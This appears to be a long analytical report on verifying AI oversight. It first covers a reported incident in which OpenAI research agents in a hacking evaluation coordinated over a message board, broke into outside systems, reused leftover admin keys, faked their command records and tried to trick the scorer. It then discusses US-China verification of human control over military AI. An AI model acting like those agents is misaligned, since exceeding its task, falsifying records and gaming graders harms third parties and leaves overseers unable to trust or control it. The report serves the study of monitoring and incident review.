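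| Agents take control of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | A monitoring tool, the same day | OpenAI stops the ExploitGym tests |

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated correctly linked the activity to ExploitGym and to agents exchanging messages. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and the break-in began two weeks later. An auditor who checked only whether monitoring was running that day would have found no problem.

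OpenAI says that even after the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the messages between agents. This was partly because the security staff were looking for intruders, while the agents were part of an authorised test. Each alert seemed to have an innocent explanation, because an agent in a hacking test is expected to try to hack things.

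### One more checkpoint

The clean-up provides the clearest evidence on the first condition. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the attack, and had locked the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

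OpenAI took six days after the reported shutdown to find the last known copy, even though it had very favorable conditions for the search. It owned the machines and knew which family of models it was looking for. Teams from across the company worked on the response, reported to senior executives and had help from the security company CrowdStrike.

This was a single checkpoint, and OpenAI doesn't report that it did any harm or left the company's systems. But if a developer can overlook a copy while urgently looking for it, an outside verifier shouldn't assume that the developer's ordinary list is complete. A copy with little traffic is easy to miss, even for a company that isn't hiding it.

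The model ledger that Rinberg and colleagues propose could help with this kind of search if it also recorded which machines had loaded each checkpoint. To cover derivatives, it would also need to record each model's parent. OpenAI is developing a tool that would let staff find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. That would help them stop a dangerous test quickly, but they would still need a list of copies doing other work.

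Stopping a copy also doesn't undo what it did. On 19 July, agents powered by a different research model found security keys that the earlier agents had left in a shared storage area, and used them to regain administrator access. So after a violation, a developer has to search for leftover files like these keys as well as running copies.

### Monitoring every workload connected to tools

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads such as the ExploitGym tests. By the time of its August report, OpenAI had extended it to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to evaluations of its leading models. The company still aimed to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools, but the report does not give the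 percentage covered so far.

The new system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands in one part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt them if the monitor had detected an early step.

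OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and improving its detection of that kind of behaviour. An early warning might not have changed the outcome, since the June warning came two weeks before the break-in. The instruction to pause unless staff can rule out a problem may therefore matter more than the additional monitoring.

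OpenAI also tested the safeguards it uses for customers. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it examined. When OpenAI ran the models with the standard instructions and software of its coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. These results are also self-reported, but they suggest that OpenAI had better safeguards on the copies serving its customers than on an unreleased model it was testing for hacking ability.

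A developer that can't watch every run equally closely can at least concentrate on the riskiest. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them work for longer. Long runs on tasks that no model has solved are therefore an obvious place to look, although this pattern comes from one evaluation.

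### Records that agents can alter

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the record is accurate. The agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had cheated, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that in roughly 7% of them, an agent had at least once made it appear to run a different command from the one it really ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments.

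OpenAI reports, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of the agents' actions affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two concern different runs or different logs. METR's reviewers worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied and described as unredacted. A monitor reading the same transcripts would have seen the false commands too.

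The agents' reasoning provides some protection. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the commands could detect when they don't match. It would be safer to also keep a record that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic, and compare it with what the agent wrote.

### What the outside reviewers could establish

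Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

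The reviewers had to work out whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The reviewers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

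This is a practical way to test completeness, because it compares two records of the same events. An agent missing from the transcripts would still have left messages on the board. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had a

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

chance of including at least one of theirs. But both records came from OpenAI, and an agent that never used the board would appear in neither. The test therefore supports METR's account of who took part in the discussion, not a count of every copy OpenAI was running.

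Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents in the attack were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and it warns that these agents made errors, some of which it may not have caught.

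METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation from METR's review. METR also couldn't query the main research model or look directly at data on OpenAI's infrastructure. Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but because of these limits, OpenAI is still the only source for its monitoring coverage, the dates of its alerts and the claim that it has found every copy of the research model.

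### What outsiders can ask for

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. They could then compare the list of running models with the chips in use and test the monitors with planted violations, though the plan as reported doesn't commit Anthropic to either check. Even with this access, the evaluators might not get a complete list, since OpenAI's own employees overlooked a checkpoint.

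METR wants independent investigations to become normal after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether several instances worked together. They would also look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would examine the oversight of the copies involved in an incident, but it wouldn't require the developer to count its other copies.

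Companies have also begun to publish more. In mid-September, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and released the first six reports, according to The Business Times. Anthropic plans to update its figures on agents and monitoring regularly. But a company can report only the behaviour it knows about. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim's announcement, before it knew its own agents were responsible.

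California and EU law go further than these voluntary reports in some respects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, by default every three months. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and secure the models. A developer could comply with these duties without listing its running copies or giving technical proof that a monitor ran on each one.

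An auditor could test the first condition fairly cheaply with a drill. The auditor would name a checkpoint without warning, ask the developer to find every replica running it or a close derivative, and time the search. The auditor could also have a trusted employee start a few low-traffic copies beforehand, then see how many the developer found. The drill would show whether an honest developer could find its own copies, though it wouldn't expose a developer determined to hide one.

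## Could rival states verify each other's use of AI?

In November 2026, the United States and China reportedly agreed on a rule on military use of AI. The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

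The public evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general call from Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. It also reports that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's rule would cover many more decisions than that 2024 agreement.

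*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. The required human role is also unclear. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

### What a verifier would have to show

The rule applies to every AI system that takes part in military decisions. To meet the first condition, each state would have to know about every copy of these systems that the other is running. Some run in data centres, but others run on drones, ships or laptops in a command post. An army could also ask a model it bought for logistics to plan an attack, so each state would have to know about copies with no official combat role too.

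The oversight required under the second condition is human involvement. A protected chip could hold back an order until an officer signed it with a personal key, and record every signature. The record would show that somebody used the key before the order went out, but not that the officer had read the recommendation, had enough information to question it or felt free to refuse.

Suppose software sends an officer 1,200 recommendations in a ten-hour shift. That leaves 30 seconds for each, and a log of 1,200 approvals would look much the same whether she considered each one or approved them all out of habit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Every approval in the log might then be genuine, even though the commanders were in practice deferring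 to the machine.

A better test would be to plant bad recommendations during an exercise and count how many the officers reject. If they rejected all 29 out of 29, the verifier could be 95% confident that they would reject at least 90% of similar recommendations. But the state would have to let a rival design or watch the test, and officers may be more careful in an exercise than in a battle.

### When is cheating worth the risk?

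A verifier can't check every military decision. Cankaya argues that verification between rivals doesn't need to be perfect, using a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary, in their sense, is a party that wants to cheat without anyone finding out. The risk of discovery deters it if

d × L > G,

where d is the probability of detection, L is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain from cheating. If d is 50%, L must be more than twice G. If d is 1%, L must be more than 100 times G.

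Repeated cheating favours the verifier because a single failure exposes a covert violator, whereas an open attacker can fail and try again. A state that breaks a rule once a day, with a 1% risk of detection each time, has a 97% chance of being caught at least once within a year. The verifier can therefore check random samples instead of trying to block every violation.

But an alarm doesn't always indicate a violation. A hash may fail to match because someone cheated, or because of a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. If the verifier makes a million checks a day and one in a million fails for a harmless reason, there will be about 365 false alarms a year, and a single real detection would be one alarm among 366. If the accused state can dismiss that detection as a malfunction, the threat of discovery deters much less. With a 50% chance of detection but only a 20%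 chance that other governments accept the finding, the effective value of d is 10%.

Overreacting is dangerous too. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as deliberate. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them. Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity:

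1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts.
2. It checks the suspicious site, activity or staff more intensively.
3. It asks for more detailed test results and, if necessary, for people to inspect the prover's code.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some data centres during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

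A state is unlikely to switch off military systems at a rival's request during a crisis, which is when suspicion would probably be highest.

A prover could also build a replica of the verification system, rehearse evasion methods on it in secret and use only the reliable ones. Suppose three independent checks would each catch an unrehearsed violation half the time, and so catch 87.5% of such violations together. If practice lets the prover evade each check 99% of the time, the three together catch only about 3%. Cankaya replies that the prover would still have to evade every check on every attempt. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks, so that experts can look for flaws, and keeping others secret. Secrecy would limit rehearsal, but it would also give the prover less reason to trust the checks.

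Finally, a state may gain so much from cheating that no realistic penalty would deter it. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and even military attacks as possible responses, all of which would hurt both sides. A penalty also deters less once it is in place, and the United States has already imposed some. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including rented ones in other countries.

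The deterrent would be even weaker in a war. Sanctions would hardly stop a government that thought faster AI decisions could save it from defeat, especially if it was already fighting the country that would impose them. The covert-adversary model therefore suits a peacetime rule, such as a ban on unregistered models, much better than human control of wartime operations.

### Six layers of verification

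The probability of detection, d, depends on the verifier's methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in a working paper that hadn't been formally peer reviewed. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, with the others as backup. The table applies their analysis to the two conditions.

| Layer | Could it detect an unknown copy? | Could it detect missing oversight on a known copy? |
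|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Yes, on chips that have them | Yes, from signed records of what the chip ran |
| Network taps | Yes, at monitored sites | Yes, by comparing traffic with the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Only a large operation | Yes, if the re-run sample includes the violation |
| Whistleblowers | If one of the few people involved reports it | More likely if many people use the system |
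| Interviews | If someone involved gives it away | More likely if many people use the system |
| National intelligence | Possibly, even at an undeclared site | Possibly, but hard to prove to others |

Baker and colleagues designed these layers for very large projects. They think only the first two might also cover small-scale use of an advanced model, if its weights were encrypted for monitored chips. The other layers are less suitable because a small operation needs few people and can fall within the sensors' margin of error.

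The two promising layers, secure chips and network taps, are also the hardest to build. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing machines, but taps that monitor all the traffic between chips would require new hardware beside the chips.

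Neither layer would help much with a drone that carries a single chip and makes decisions on board. Inspectors could examine the drone before a flight, but its owner could load different software after the inspection.

Adding layers also helps less than it might seem, because a cheater will look for the least protected route. A verifier might monitor known data centres almost perfectly and still have little chance of finding a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

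### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The three layers that rely on people don't require new technology, so states could use them now. Whistleblowing already works in some areas of domestic law. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million. It pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, so their reports contributed to at least $2 billion in fines.

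Those whistleblowers had some protection under the law. An engineer who reports to a rival power might face prosecution as a spy, and might not be able to send the report at all. Baker and colleagues point out that tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating online, weren't designed for people under video surveillance or people whose computers have hidden backdoors. They suggest meetings in person:

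1. The verifier secures a small office near the developer's own.
2. The developer regularly sends relevant employees there. All visits last equally long, so a long conversation doesn't give a whistleblower away.
3. Each employee reads the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see the screen.
4. The employee can tell the verifier whether the declarations are accurate. The verifier takes a hash of them to confirm that the developer made the same claims elsewhere.

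The developer might send impostors or leave out the employees who know most. The verifier could use publications and social media to identify the right people, and test whether the people sent know what their jobs require. Impostors could also report the deception. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose whom to see.

Evading the technical layers would require specialists, who would be additional potential witnesses. One researcher estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report violations. The verifier would probably miss any specialists an intelligence agency had trained in secret.

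Some violations would have far more witnesses than others. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, but a handful of people can run a hidden copy. If an army removed the approval step from systems in hundreds of units, thousands of operators might notice. It could instead install a hidden setting that removes the step only in wartime, which perhaps only a few engineers and officers would know about before a war.

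Rewards could encourage people to report violations, but also to make false accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report, and mention asylum as a further incentive. They also expect automation to reduce the number of human witnesses. Developers might have to train AIs that do engineering work to report violations. Somebody could remove that training, but that person would then be a potential witness.

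Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it, because people who lie may contradict one another. They are also the most direct of the six layers for checking whether a person weighed a decision. An interviewer could ask several officers separately what information they used and which recommendations they rejected. Officers who approved everything automatically might give vague answers. But a government could coach its officers, and it would probably refuse to let a rival ask about recent operations. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because they could be abused.

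Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the consent of the country being checked. The IAEA often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. But an agency that wants to protect a source may not be able to show its evidence, so other countries would have to take its word.

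Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about spying in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report. They think spying can reveal the general pattern of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but can't reliably reveal what the chips compute. A well-placed source might still expose a single hidden copy.

### Secrecy, exemptions and shared sites

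The more a state reveals to prove its compliance, the more a rival can learn about its weaknesses. Harack and colleagues consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. For the rule on human involvement, convincing evidence might include the targets, the AI's recommendations and the time the officers took to decide. Even a stream of hashes could show when an army was busy, unless the army sent the same number of hashes at fixed times every day.

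Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that cryptographic proofs that keep the underlying data private could reduce the conflict. Some Chinese researchers also favour technical evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, kept so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

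The two states could agree on a program that checks one state's secret log of strikes for whether an approval came before each one, and reveals only the result. The program would miss unlogged strikes, but the other state could ask about strikes it had observed itself. A correct answer would still prove only that someone had signed the approval before the strike.

Many governments would want to exempt their armed forces from inspection. An exemption would make an agreement on civilian AI easier to sign, but it would let a state move a forbidden project to a military site. It would also make the rule on human involvement impossible to verify, since that rule is about military use. Cankaya expects states to need strong verification especially if the agreement covers military systems, because secret cheating could then bring a strategic advantage.

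Sites that serve both civilian and military customers are even harder to verify. If a state exempted 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, those chips could fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each able to run a copy of a model the size of Kimi K2.5. The verifier could account for all of the other 90,000 chips and still know nothing about those copies.

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then enter a civilian data centre without seeing military equipment. Separation wouldn't stop an army from copying a model from the civilian site, so the verifier would also have to monitor any weights leaving the site. States have disclosed sensitive locations before. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. However, the location of a base reveals much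 less than a list of targets.

### What the two states could agree on first

Harack and colleagues rate several possible agreements by how well states could verify them, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
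| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements are approximate, but they show how unusual the Trump–Xi rule is as a starting point. It falls closest to the last row, where Harack and colleagues expect the least from verification. Their "yes" for data centres depends on building and installing new verification hardware, and one version also needs a data centre that both sides have verified. They reach that answer despite some pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites.

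Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes verifying narrower technical claims. A state might show that certain chips run only inference, that they serve a specific model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. The claim about a tested model comes closest to meeting the second condition, but it covers only those chips. Verifying any of the three would not reveal a copy running elsewhere.

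Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It is building a pilot on one rack of H200 chips that combines network taps with re-running declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Such independent attacks would show more about d than a demonstration with a cooperative operator.

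Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about timing than Harack and colleagues. Their joint US-Chinese paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum, covers verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say these mechanisms vary in maturity, and they want the two countries to turn broad goals into checkable claims and develop methods both sides trust.

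A joint experiment would fit all three proposals. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, each country could install the other's monitoring equipment on one rack running a public model, so neither would have to expose secret weights. Each could then start hidden copies or skip the required filter and see what the other detected.

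Other proposals focus on talks. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends adapting existing military channels and reviewing incidents jointly, which could help the two countries resolve ambiguous alarms. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests official talks about military AI that build on the 2024 nuclear agreement. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

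The two governments could begin talks on the human involvement rule by defining which operations are major and what a person must do before one begins. They could do this without inspecting anything or revealing secrets. Without these definitions, they could have complete records of an operation and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic could accept these first steps and still doubt they will lead to a verified treaty. The methods work best for large civilian data centres, while the most worrying violations may involve a few servers or a weapon in the field. Ansari's low ratings against highly capable states support this doubt. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they concede that a state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

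Weak verification could also do harm. If inspectors reliably found large violations but missed small ones, an honest state might relax its defences while its rival kept a secret capability. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. A sceptic might conclude that a state is safer if it assumes its rival is cheating and prepares accordingly.

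The politics are difficult too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent described American labs' technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a human would slow those decisions.

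Both governments have their own reasons to keep people in control, because a mistaken attack by an AI system could start a war that neither wants. In peacetime, they might therefore largely follow the rule even without inspections. That self-interest is least reliable in a fast-moving war, when a commander may worry more about delay than about making a mistake.

Supporters of verification can also point to arms control. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and eventually helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. That treaty banned whole categories of missile, so finding a hidden one was enough to establish a violation, whereas an inspector who finds an AI model in a command centre still has to learn how the officers use it.
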